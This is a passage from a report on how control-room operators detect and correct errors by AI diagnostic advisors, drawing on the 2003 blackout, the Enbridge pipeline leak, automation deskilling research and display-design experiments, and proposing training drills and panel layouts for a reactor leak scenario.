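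The commentators agreed that the failures in most experiments are unlike those in real work. Experimenters often scatter errors at random, so participants can learn how often the machine fails but not when to expect it. Operators in real control rooms may learn that the machine is unreliable in particular conditions, such as during start-up or after maintenance on a certain sensor. Laboratory results may therefore underestimate how often operators catch familiar failures and overestimate how often they catch failures that nobody has thought of.

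### An alarm system that fell silent

Accident investigations can show how such failures look from inside a control room. Two are especially relevant, although neither accident involved AI. In both, investigators could use phone recordings and computer logs to reconstruct what the staff knew.

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in the area run by the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, where alarm software had stalled early in the afternoon. The official US-Canadian task force reconstructed the sequence:

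| Local time | What happened | What reached the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalled | Nothing; new alarms stopped appearing |
| 14:27 | A high-voltage line tripped and reconnected | A neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 to ask about it |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The main alarm server failed, then its backup | Displays updated slowly; computer staff knew of the server failure but did not tell the operators |
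| 15:05 | Another line touched a tree and tripped | No alarm |
| 15:19 | The neighbouring utility confirmed the 14:27 event | The operator replied that there had been no alarm and so saw no problem |
| 15:32 to 15:41 | Two more major lines tripped | More calls from outside; operators began to realise that their computers were in trouble |
| 16:05 | A further line overloaded and tripped | The blackout began to spread beyond control |

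The operators made an omission error. Their control system was still collecting measurements, so they could have found the first lost line by calling up the right display. But they had no particular reason to look, because a quiet alarm screen normally means that the grid is fine, and the screen looked the same when the alarm system had failed.

The neighbouring utility had its own instruments at the other end of the line, so its phone report that the line had tripped was independent of the failed software. This was good evidence, but the FirstEnergy operator trusted his alarm system, which had stayed silent. It would have been more useful to ask why the system had missed an event that the other utility had recorded.

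By the time the staff understood the problem, they had less than half an hour left to act. The task force found that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might still have prevented the wider blackout. The staff would have had to black out many customers deliberately, a hard decision when they had just learned that their information about the grid was out of date.

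### A leak that everyone explained away

On the evening of 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge burst near Marshall, Michigan, while operators in Edmonton, some 2,500 kilometres away, were shutting it down for a planned stop. Pressure near the break fell to zero and the leak-detection software raised alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that control room staff took more than 17 hours to recognise the leak.

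The staff thought they were dealing with column separation, in which a pocket of vapour forms where the pressure inside the pipe is low. This condition is common and fairly harmless, but it can look much like a leak because more oil goes into the line than comes out. The usual remedy is to pump in more oil until the pocket fills.

The operators restarted the line twice the next morning, for about an hour and then about half an hour, and the alarms returned each time. The specialist who interpreted the leak-detection system attributed them to column separation, and the operators accepted this. According to the Safety Board, about 81% of the roughly 843,000 gallons of oil escaped during those two restarts.

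In this case the machine was right. The staff wrongly overrode it because they knew the software often gave false alarms when the flow in a pipeline was changing. They needed a way to distinguish this alarm from the false ones, so telling them that machines make mistakes would not have helped.

Enbridge required staff to shut the line down if they could not resolve a possible column separation within 10 minutes. The Safety Board found that the control room had come to accept departures from this rule. The board also criticised the staff for giving more weight to the specialist's mistaken interpretation than to reliable signs of a leak, including the zero pressure.

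Residents near the pipeline had been phoning the emergency services about a strong smell since the evening of the break, but nobody passed their reports to Enbridge. During the restarts, a regional manager took the lack of calls to the company as a reason to doubt that there was a leak. The control room learned of the leak at 11:17 on the morning after the break, when a gas company employee who had seen oil on the ground rang to report it.

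An AI advisor in the specialist's place, trained on years of restarts in which such alarms had been false, might have labelled the event "column separation, 97% probability" and recommended more pumping. That figure could be accurate for restarts in general. These two cases show which kinds of evidence failed to change people's minds, but not how often staff get such decisions right, because investigators select accidents in which something went badly wrong.

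### When people do catch the error

Independent evidence helps most when it would differ depending on which explanation is true. At Marshall, more pressure and volume readings did little to settle whether the cause was a leak or column separation, because the staff could fit them to either. Someone walking along the pipeline could have settled it. A plant that installs an AI advisor could work out in advance which readings would distinguish the likely faults and which of those the advisor does not use.

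Operators also need a reason to check the machine, such as the early failure of the aid in Manzey and colleagues' second microworld experiment. Other studies likewise find that people often miss a machine's first failure and do better with later ones. But the Marshall staff had seen many false alarms, and that experience misled them. Knowing how a particular machine fails seems to help, for example knowing that a stalled alarm system looks the same as a working one when there are no alarms. Operators may forget this after years of correct advice.

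Extra time helps only if people use it to reconsider. The FirstEnergy operators had nearly two hours between the loss of their alarms and the start of the uncontrolled blackout, and the Enbridge staff had all night. Both groups spent much of that time acting on their first explanation. Enbridge's 10-minute rule was sound because it did not require anyone to find the cause before making the pipeline safe. A reactor crew could use a similar limit for the charging leak and trip the reactor if they could not confirm the advisor's diagnosis in time. The limit would have to be short, and the crew would have to keep to it even when the advisor's diagnosis sounded certain.

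A colleague is most useful when looking at different information. In Edmonton, the operators and the specialist were discussing largely the same data, so their agreement added little. In both accidents, the people with the best information were outside the control room: a neighbouring utility with its own instruments, and a gas worker standing near the oil. In a nuclear plant, a second operator who reads the same advisor screen may repeat the first operator's mistake, but a field operator who finds water in the wrong room can expose it.

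Even an outside report can fail to change an operator's decision. The FirstEnergy operator heard twice from a well-informed colleague and still believed his own alarm screen. A control room could require the crew to treat any outside report that contradicts the advisor as a possible failure of the advisor, and to check the plant without it until they have explained the difference. This would take some time whenever the outside report was mistaken, but in Ohio the check would have meant calling up one display.

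## Does the ability to catch errors fade with long use, and can training keep it?

An operator can easily call up the right display if they remember which one it is and what it should show. People keep that knowledge mostly by using it, and an AI advisor gives them fewer occasions to do so. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in process plants in *Ironies of Automation*, long before AI advisors existed. Most of her paper is about automatic control, but her argument also covers computer advice.

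### Bainbridge's argument

1. Designers automate what they can. The operator is left to watch the machine and to take over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires skill and knowledge, which fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. After years of watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice.
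3. It also requires a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one.
4. The machine tends to need help when the plant is behaving unusually. The operator then needs more skill than normal, and has less.
5. Watching the machine does not avoid the problem. People can't look effectively for more than about half an hour at something that rarely changes. Nor can they check in real time a computer that weighs more factors than they can. They can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, which takes the knowledge that is fading.

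Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. She adds that operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice in being "intelligent".

When she wrote, experiments already supported the half-hour limit and the contrast between experienced and inexperienced operators. Later studies have tested whether skills fade, with mixed results. The fourth step rests more on plausible reasoning than on findings. The most important claim here, that faded skills make people worse at judging the machine, has the least evidence. Nobody seems to have measured the catch rate of the same operators before and after years with an advisor.

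### Pilots without their automation

The most detailed evidence comes from studies of pilots, all on older automation. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skill but become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

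In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked whether the same split appears in people who fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator.

Most of the pilots could still fly well by hand, although only two said they ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They had more trouble navigating without the flight computer, and none of them practised doing so. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the radio beacon and 15 could fly to it, so nearly all of them remembered how the equipment worked. But seven misjudged the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

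The experimenters also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally announce them.

| Hidden fault | Pilots who remarked on it | Compared other instruments | Flew into trouble | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 left their assigned altitude | 13 |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 left their assigned heading | 9 |
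| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was odd, but they were less reliable at investigating it. For the first two faults, a correct instrument was available elsewhere in the cockpit, but about a third of the pilots did not appear to look at it. All five who failed to compare altimeters left their assigned altitude. An operator who senses that the advisor's diagnosis is odd could likewise fail to check the radiation monitor.

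Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that skills fade when pilots stop following what the automation is doing. The correlation fits that idea, but easily distracted people might make more errors anyway.

The study also can't show how much skill the pilots lost. All 16 said they had once trained thoroughly in this kind of navigation, but nobody had tested them at the time. The good news about manual flying is not settled either. *Flying the Needles* (2016), which tested 126 airline pilots, reports that automation does erode fine-motor flying skill. This dispute matters less for a control room, because closing a valve on a screen takes little dexterity, and the main concern is whether operators keep the skill to diagnose the leak.

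### Doctors after three months with AI

The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres began using software that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in examinations without AI during the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

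That rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. If the AI caused it, skilled people became clearly worse at unaided work within months.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, argues that the two groups of patients probably still differ despite the adjustment. She also notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which strongly affects how much they find.

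In the same study, doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without AI in the earlier period. This is a reason for caution, because either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones, as a possible explanation because the two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops. It can't be the whole explanation, since the rate fell at all four centres and regression to the mean would tend to raise the low rates.

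The finding justifies testing for skill loss, but it is too weak to be used to estimate how large any loss is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI.

### What people learn while an aid helps them

An aid could also affect what people learn in the first place. Rodriguez, Schaffer and colleagues tested this in two online experiments (*Knowledge Complacency and Decision Support Systems*, 2019). In one, 526 people chose films with the help of a recommender. In the other, 529 people played a repeated game about sharing a restaurant bill, with a program suggesting what to order. Everyone took a test about the films or the game before and after.

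The researchers had expected people to learn more when the aid gave explanations, let them adjust it, or made errors that forced them to think. All three features lowered final scores compared with a plain, accurate aid. The drop was 0.3 to 0.6 in the researchers' model, or at most about half a standard deviation. The effect of explanations in the film experiment was not quite statistically significant.

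People who could adjust the film recommender used it more, and Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that this gave them a skewed picture. For example, a horror fan who sees mostly horror films may conclude that horror is the highest-rated genre. An operator who sees the plant mainly through an advisor could similarly misjudge which faults are common.

No group worked without an aid, so the experiments can't show that aids in general reduce learning. They also lasted an hour or less and tested facts that participants had little reason to remember.

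### What carries over to control rooms

Licensed reactor operators already train regularly in simulators. The charging leak is so rare that they must get most of their practice with it there, so an advisor in the plant would take away little real experience of such leaks. It could still reduce the everyday reading of flows and levels that teaches operators what normal looks like. Simulator training would also suffer if the plant added the advisor to its simulator and used it in every session.

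Refinery operators may have more practice to lose. An operator who deals with a minor upset every few weeks gets practice on the job, as the endoscopists did, and an advisor that handles those upsets takes it away.

Regular simulator training does not guarantee that pilots will handle faults well. Seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the three faults no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may be limited to a few familiar failures.

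The studies also leave out the operators Bainbridge worried about most, those who have never run a plant by hand. She thought that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once done so, and that later generations would not have those skills. The pilots and doctors in the studies had all learned to work unaided. An operator who trains with an AI advisor from the first day might develop much less skill at working without one.

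### What seeing failures teaches

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) used the same simulated life-support system as Manzey and colleagues' later experiments. The experimenters told all 23 engineering students in the analysis that the diagnostic aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenters told them afterwards which faults they had overlooked. For the rest, it worked perfectly during training. In the test, the aid missed two of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last one.

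| Result in the test | Only warned about failures | Had seen missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

A warning alone did very little, since most people who received one still overlooked the first fault the system missed. After that experience, they did almost as well as those who had been trained. The training had in effect let people experience their first failure in the classroom instead of on the job, which would matter a lot in a plant where one missed leak is serious.

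But people who had learned to look for missed faults still accepted a wrong diagnosis as often as everyone else. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper used wrong diagnoses to train people instead. According to Bahner and colleagues' summary, these trainees checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but did not search more for faults when the aid reported none.

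More checking does not guarantee fewer commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. But in a later experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people who had seen an early wrong diagnosis were also much less likely to follow the final wrong one.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. That is compatible with these results if "prevent" means "eliminate". A more important limitation is that Bahner and colleagues tested people on the day they were trained, so nobody knows whether the benefit would last until the next refresher course.

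Guidance on training people to work with AI is only starting to appear. European endoscopists recently published a curriculum for using AI safely, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. But Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers on the Polish study, says in Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

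Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (October 2026) reports that Nuclearn and GSE Solutions plan to let simulator instructors write scenarios in plain language and receive automatic summaries of how trainees performed. This could make it easier to vary the faults in a drill. The announcement gives no results from training.

### Drills for the charging leak

Since each kind of failure seems to teach its own lesson, a training programme should include all of them. For the leak, it could look like this:

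| Session | What the crew faces | What the instructor records |
|---|---|---|
| No advisor | A leak in section A, with the advisor off from the start | Time to locate the leak or trip the reactor, and the evidence used |
| Correct advice | A leak in A, which the advisor marks correctly | Wrong overrides and time lost to checking |
| Wrong advice | A leak in A, while a drifting flow meter makes the advisor mark B | Whether the crew closes the wrong valve, and which reading exposes the error |
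| Silent advisor | The feed tank falls while the advisor's diagram shows no fault | Time until someone starts looking for a leak |
| Advisor lost mid-event | The advisor fails two minutes after marking a section | Whether the crew notices, and how soon it can say what the plant is doing |

Nobody has tested this programme as a whole. The session without the advisor maintains the crew's diagnostic skill and gives the plant a baseline that the pilot study lacked. In the last session, the crew has to work out the state of the plant itself, a task it may have left to the advisor. The instructor could blank the screen in one run and freeze it on an old diagnosis in another, since a frozen screen is harder to notice than a blank one.

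The causes should vary too. If the cause is always a drifting flow meter, crews will learn to suspect flow meters. Bainbridge similarly argues that simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general problem-solving strategies. For the leak, one such strategy is to look for a reading that the advisor did not use.

A discussion after each run matters because a crew that closed the wrong valve may not realise why the plant got worse. Mengelkoch and colleagues found a marked decline after four months, so holding sessions more often than that is a reasonable starting point. But their pilots had stopped flying altogether, and operators who are still at work may forget more slowly. The instructor could tell from the records whether the interval is too long. Some scenarios could come from the tests done before the advisor enters service, if the crews have not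 already seen them.

### Should the failures come as a surprise?

An announced failure can test whether a crew can diagnose a leak once it knows the advisor is wrong, but not whether the crew would have checked the advice without being told. Only unannounced failures can measure the catch rate, because real failures come without warning.

The main objection is that frequent surprises teach operators to expect too many errors. Suppose a quarter of the drills contain wrong advice, while the advisor in the plant is wrong 1% of the time. An operator with a d′ of 2, as in the earlier example, learns to make as few mistakes as possible in the drills and then judges advice the same way in the plant. Of every 1,000 pieces of advice there, 10 would be wrong. The operator would catch about 7 of those but would also reject about 60 correct ones. Even if following wrong advice does ten times as much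 harm as rejecting correct advice, the overall result is only slightly better than never checking.

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cites a study by Ephrath in which computer help made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Planting false advice on the live advisor would also be dangerous, so it should be done only in a simulator.

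Instructors could tell crews that failures are far more common in the drills than in the plant, without revealing which sessions contain them. They could also show the advisor's actual record and discuss wrong overrides as seriously as missed errors. A plant can collect such a record within months for common alarms, but it has none for a leak it has never had, and operators may well judge the advisor's reliability there from the drills.

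## Which display choices help operators check advice?

A crew trained to look for readings that the AI advisor did not use still has to find them in time, and the layout of the advice can make that easier or harder. Layout also affects how readily operators accept advice, and some display features make both right and wrong advice more convincing. A feature therefore helps only if it increases how often operators catch wrong advice without leading them to override too much correct advice. Few display experiments report both rates. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025), a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, proposes a way to separate the two rates for language models at nuclear plants, but it has no data yet.

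### Showing what the automation is doing

Transparency is the extent to which an interface shows what a machine is doing, on what evidence and with what certainty. Some engineers use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for technology that works so smoothly that nobody notices it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call these two ideas "seeing-into" and "seeing-through" respectively.

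Boeing took the seeing-through approach with the software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes. It left the software out of the flight manual and gave pilots no way to tell what was pushing the aircraft's nose down. Showing operators everything would almost certainly overload them, though, and Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that designers should do so. Hidden automation can also work well. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids without alerting the driver, and it saves thousands of lives a year.

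The most relevant evidence comes from three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, all reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). The table gives the results for the more transparent interface, as summarised in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022).

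| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Controllers, protection systems and automatic programs for individual components | Software that carried out whole procedures during a cold start-up |
| What the interface added | Automatic activity shown next to each component, detailed displays of controllers, and messages about what the automation was doing | Separate displays with the current step, alerts, planned actions and a history |
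| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Noticing deviations in the process | Better | Worse |
| Checking system information | Not reported | Less often |
| Reaching the goals of the task | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in experiment 1, better in experiment 2 | No difference |

The review gives the direction of each result but not its size, and it does not make clear whether some of the gains appeared in both of the first two experiments. Those two experiments may be the ones Britt and colleagues described in 2002, so counting the two publications as separate evidence would be unwise.

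In the first experiment, the messages identified the equipment that had failed. In the second, some messages also gave the reason for the failure, and situation awareness improved only with those. But the questionnaire used to measure awareness may reflect how well informed operators feel more than how well informed they are.

The third experiment seems to be the 2009 start-up study at Halden. Skraaning and colleagues cite it as a case where extra displays distracted operators from their main work. That would explain why crews noticed fewer deviations, since reading about the software took time away from the plant.

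### Which experiment resembles an AI advisor?

In the leak case, an AI advisor shares features with both kinds of automation. Its diagnosis concerns particular pipes and meters, so the interface can show the evidence beside them, as in the first two experiments. But it also reasons at length about the plant, and designers tend to give it its own panel, as in the third. We cannot tell from the experiments whether the type of automation or the separate displays made the difference, because both changed together.

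An AI advisor proposes actions for the operator to accept or refuse, unlike automation that acts itself. Six of the 17 studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review examined this task, and transparency generally helped participants in those studies. In one of them, participants accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones. Few of these participants were experts, though, and many of the tasks were military.

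Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked people to choose an uncrewed vehicle for a mission with an aid that was right 75% of the time. People used the aid more accurately when the display also showed how the aid had made its calculations. The researchers note that transparency can also increase the bias towards agreeing with the aid. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found no gain in accuracy from more transparency, but people verified the advice less often and decided faster. The paper presents both as benefits, but in a control room less checking is a benefit only when the advice is right.

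Reviewers disagree about whether transparency helps. Van de Merwe and colleagues see a trend in its favour, but Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies statistically and could not conclude that it improves task performance on average. A trend across studies can hide how small or uncertain the individual effects are, so Rajabiyazdi's result is the safer guide to what a plant should expect. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy when operators could choose how much to see, compared with a fixed setting.

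Operators can learn some of how an AI advisor works before an upset, so the display doesn't have to explain it during one. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told people before a simulated ship-navigation task which attributes an imperfect aid used. They followed the aid more and performed better. A plant could teach crews that its advisor locates leaks from flow meters and ignores the radiation monitors. However, the ship experiment rewarded compliance, so it does not show that such knowledge would help people reject wrong advice.

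### Links from each claim to the readings

If the panel displays a message that water is escaping from section B, touching the message could highlight the two flow meters it is based on in the piping diagram and show their current values. An operator could then see in seconds whether the language model that worded the diagnosis had misreported it.

Showing sources may help operators check advice. In ordinary question answering, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that people relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*). The amount of work a link saves may also matter. Grierson (2026) built a version that takes readers from a claim to the exact quotation behind it when they click, while the comparison version only opens the document. Coloured underlines show how well the quotation matches the claim.

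A claim can match the reading it links to and still be wrong. If a flow meter has drifted, the link leads to the same false reading the AI used, and checking it might make the operator more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

A display would probably help more if it linked to readings the advisor did not use and showed what each should be if the diagnosis is right. For example, it could show "If B is leaking, monitor A should be steady. It is rising." This is meant to help people like those in Manzey and colleagues' microworld who opened the right readings but did not notice that the numbers contradicted the aid. They would see the expected and actual values side by side, so they would not have to remember one while reading the other. This is an inference from the microworld results and still needs to be tested with operators.

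### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let the operator judge the reasoning as well as the answer. Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased people's reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, which suggests that an inconsistent explanation can be more useful than a polished one. A supplier that edits the inconsistencies out of its language model's text could be removing a sign that the answer may be wrong.

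Where the explanation comes from matters as well. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish systems that people can interpret by design from opaque ones that need an explanation afterwards. PRO-AID is the first kind, but a language model's paragraph about its diagnosis is an explanation added afterwards. For opaque systems, Skraaning and colleagues suggest aiming for "attainable comprehension", which means giving operators a simplified rationale. This could win an operator's trust without being complete enough to reveal a mistake.

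For the leak, a fixed layout looks safer than free text. The panel could have separate lines for readings that support the diagnosis, readings that contradict it and readings that are missing. Operators could then see when a line was empty, whereas they might not notice that a fluent paragraph had left out the radiation monitor.

### Stated confidence

A confidence figure is meant to help operators decide when to check advice more carefully. It can do this only if it is well calibrated, and language models' figures often are not. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely their answers were to be correct. Their ratings predicted how firmly they stuck to an answer better than whether it was right.

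People respond to expressions of doubt. UC Irvine (2025) reports that people overestimate the accuracy of language models, and that their confidence shifts strongly with wording such as "I am not sure the answer is A". *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, found that they were less likely to agree with the system when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. This would help operators reject wrong advice, but if a system expressed doubt about everything, they would also accept less of its correct advice.

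People may not understand what a confidence figure means. Most participants in the interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) preferred percentages to labels such as "high" and "low", yet several of them gave conflicting interpretations of confidence during the same interview. Participants tolerated a correct answer given with low confidence, but saw a wrong answer given with high confidence as a serious problem that would put them off using the system.

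The experiments that measured decisions had mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues found that showing information about the aid's confidence did not improve accuracy. In their second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from showing confidence estimates beside the recommendations. But Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found that colour-coded highlighting helped people detect errors in a language model's search results and make better decisions, with no effect on the other outcomes they measured.

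One possible reason is that highlighting can mark a particular doubtful statement, so the reader knows what to check, whereas a percentage beside a recommendation shows only that something may be wrong. This is only a guess, because the tasks also differed and nobody has compared the two displays on the same task.

*Highlight All the Phrases* (2025) found that people preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase by its factuality score, and that they found answers easier to check. These are ratings, which don't show whether people caught more errors. More detail may also undermine operators' self-confidence. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several levels of detail in displays of a language model's uncertainty, and found that self-confidence was lowest when the display attached uncertainty to individual relations in the answer. The paper's averages are inconsistent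 on whether confidence in the AI rose or fell at the same time. If self-confidence falls further than the evidence justifies, an operator who is right about section A may defer to incorrect advice.

Idaho National Laboratory's experiments on colour-coding could help settle this for nuclear work. Yamani and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that they were measuring how the colours affect behaviour, trust and eye movements, and were extending the research to compare university students with laboratory employees. No results appear to be public yet. In a control room, the colours would also have to avoid clashing with the alarms. An amber sentence meaning "uncertain" could confuse operators if it appeared next to an amber alarm meaning "act soon".

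### Asking for the operator's judgement first

The interface could hide the AI's diagnosis until the operator has touched "A", "B" or "not sure" on the piping diagram. The operator would then judge independently of the AI, so a disagreement between them would still be a useful warning.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs in *To Trust or to Think*, an online experiment with 199 people. One design made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked. Together these designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from the designs, and plant managers can't assume that everyone on a night shift will fit that description.

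*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a later experiment, was less encouraging. In it, 400 people answered logic or estimation questions on their own, then saw a language model's advice with one of three interventions and answered again. The interventions reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to accept the advice when it is right. In some situations, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the advice or wrongly rejecting it. Because everyone answered first, the experiment does not test whether answering first helps, but it does show that people who have formed their own view can still use advice badly.

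Asking operators to judge first can also make them anchor on their own diagnosis instead of the system's. Enbridge's control room staff settled early on column separation as the explanation and defended it all night. An operator who has just recorded an answer may feel obliged to stand by it, especially with colleagues watching. The "not sure" button is meant to reduce that pressure, and the system's diagnosis should appear after a few seconds even if the operator has touched nothing.

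A forced pause gives operators time to look at other readings but doesn't tell them which ones. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, discuss two more specific kinds of friction. Reflection machines ask people questions about their reasoning, and defeaters give them reasons to doubt the advice. For the leak, a reflection machine might ask, "Monitor A is rising. How would a leak in B explain that?"

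Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who follow advice without consulting contrary evidence from those who know about that evidence and follow the advice anyway. The question about monitor A could help both groups. In the second microworld experiment, only one participant clearly knew about the contrary evidence and still followed the advice, so getting people to notice the evidence seems more urgent than arguing with them about it.

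If every piece of advice comes with a question, operators will learn to dismiss the question without reading it. The interface should probably show a question only when a reading conflicts with the advice. That requires software to detect the conflicts, and it will miss some.

### Several causes instead of one

To prompt the operator to compare explanations, the panel could list "leak in B", "leak in A" and "faulty flow meter" instead of naming only B.

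Whether a ranked list of causes improves the decision depends on how well the operator can choose from it. If an advisor's first cause is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and its second is right in another 40, an operator who always picks the first will be right 950 times. Choosing from the list can gain at most 40 cases, and an operator who finds half of them gains 20. Rejecting a correct first choice in just over 2% of the 950 cases would wipe out that gain. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a list should come with an instrument reading that distinguishes the causes. A list can also anchor the operator to the causes it includes, and the real one, such as a leak in section C, may be missing.

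Designers also choose whether the aid should recommend an action at all. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing Parasuraman and Manzey, write that automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends specific actions instead of supporting the analysis. The microworld results don't clearly support this. The leak case gives a separate reason for caution. Closing the valve causes the harm, so the interface should not let an operator accept the diagnosis and close the valve with one touch.

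### Beside the alarms and the procedures

Participants in the formaldehyde experiment overlooked the suggestion box or thought it contradicted their procedures. A mark on the piping diagram, next to the alarm that prompted the advice, would be harder to miss than a box on another screen. But the mark should not look like an alarm, because an alarm shows a measurement and the advice is only an interpretation.

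Operators may trust advice too much when it looks like a procedure. In a simulated engine fire that Mosier and colleagues studied in 1992, an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots using it shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. For the leak, the panel could refer to the approved procedure by step number and use the same valve names, but keep its own suggestion visibly separate from the approved steps.

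Consistency between displays may also help operators find readings, although the evidence is weak. In *Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays*, Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald (2024) asked 25 licensed operators to answer quick questions about plant values. Twelve had a large overview display in the same style as their workstations, and they were about 90% accurate with the overview, the workstation or both. The other 13 had an overview whose layout and colour codes differed from their workstations', and they were least accurate when they had both displays, but the difference was not statistically significant.

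The second group also took about 15 seconds per question, compared with 9 in the first. Some of its members came from a different type of reactor and took twice as long as the others, so the display may not have caused the difference. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the mismatched display harmed performance, but these results don't establish that.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews control-room interfaces against its NUREG-0700 guidelines. Their general principles include consistency, timely feedback and low workload, and apply to computerised aids as well as to the rest of the interface. A supplier therefore has good reason to match the advice panel's names, colours and layout to the existing displays. But a panel that follows all of these principles could still lead an operator to close the wrong valve, because consistency and clarity also make wrong advice easier to read.

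### One panel, before and after

In the old design, a window on a side screen shows "Leak in section B, 94% confidence. Close the isolation valve." A paragraph of explanation and a button that closes the valve appear below this. An operator can read the first line and act on it in about five seconds.

The new design moves the advice onto the piping diagram. The times are rough guesses for a trained operator, and a plant would have to replace them with its own measurements.

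| Change | Reason | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| A "flow mismatch" mark appears at once, before any diagnosis | Gives an early warning without suggesting a cause | 2 seconds |
| The operator touches "A", "B" or "not sure"; the diagnosis appears then, or after 10 seconds at the latest | Keeps the first judgement independent | Up to 10 seconds |
| The two flow readings behind the diagnosis light up beside their meters | Exposes a misreported diagnosis | 5 seconds |
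| The radiation monitors and sump level appear with the values expected from a leak in B | Exposes a wrong diagnosis, using readings the advisor ignored | 8 seconds |
| The panel names the next most likely cause and a reading that would tell the two apart | Gives the operator something specific to check | 5 seconds |
| "94%" becomes "Located 46 of 50 simulated leaks; no real leak yet" | Replaces an uncalibrated figure with a record that operators can interpret | 2 seconds |
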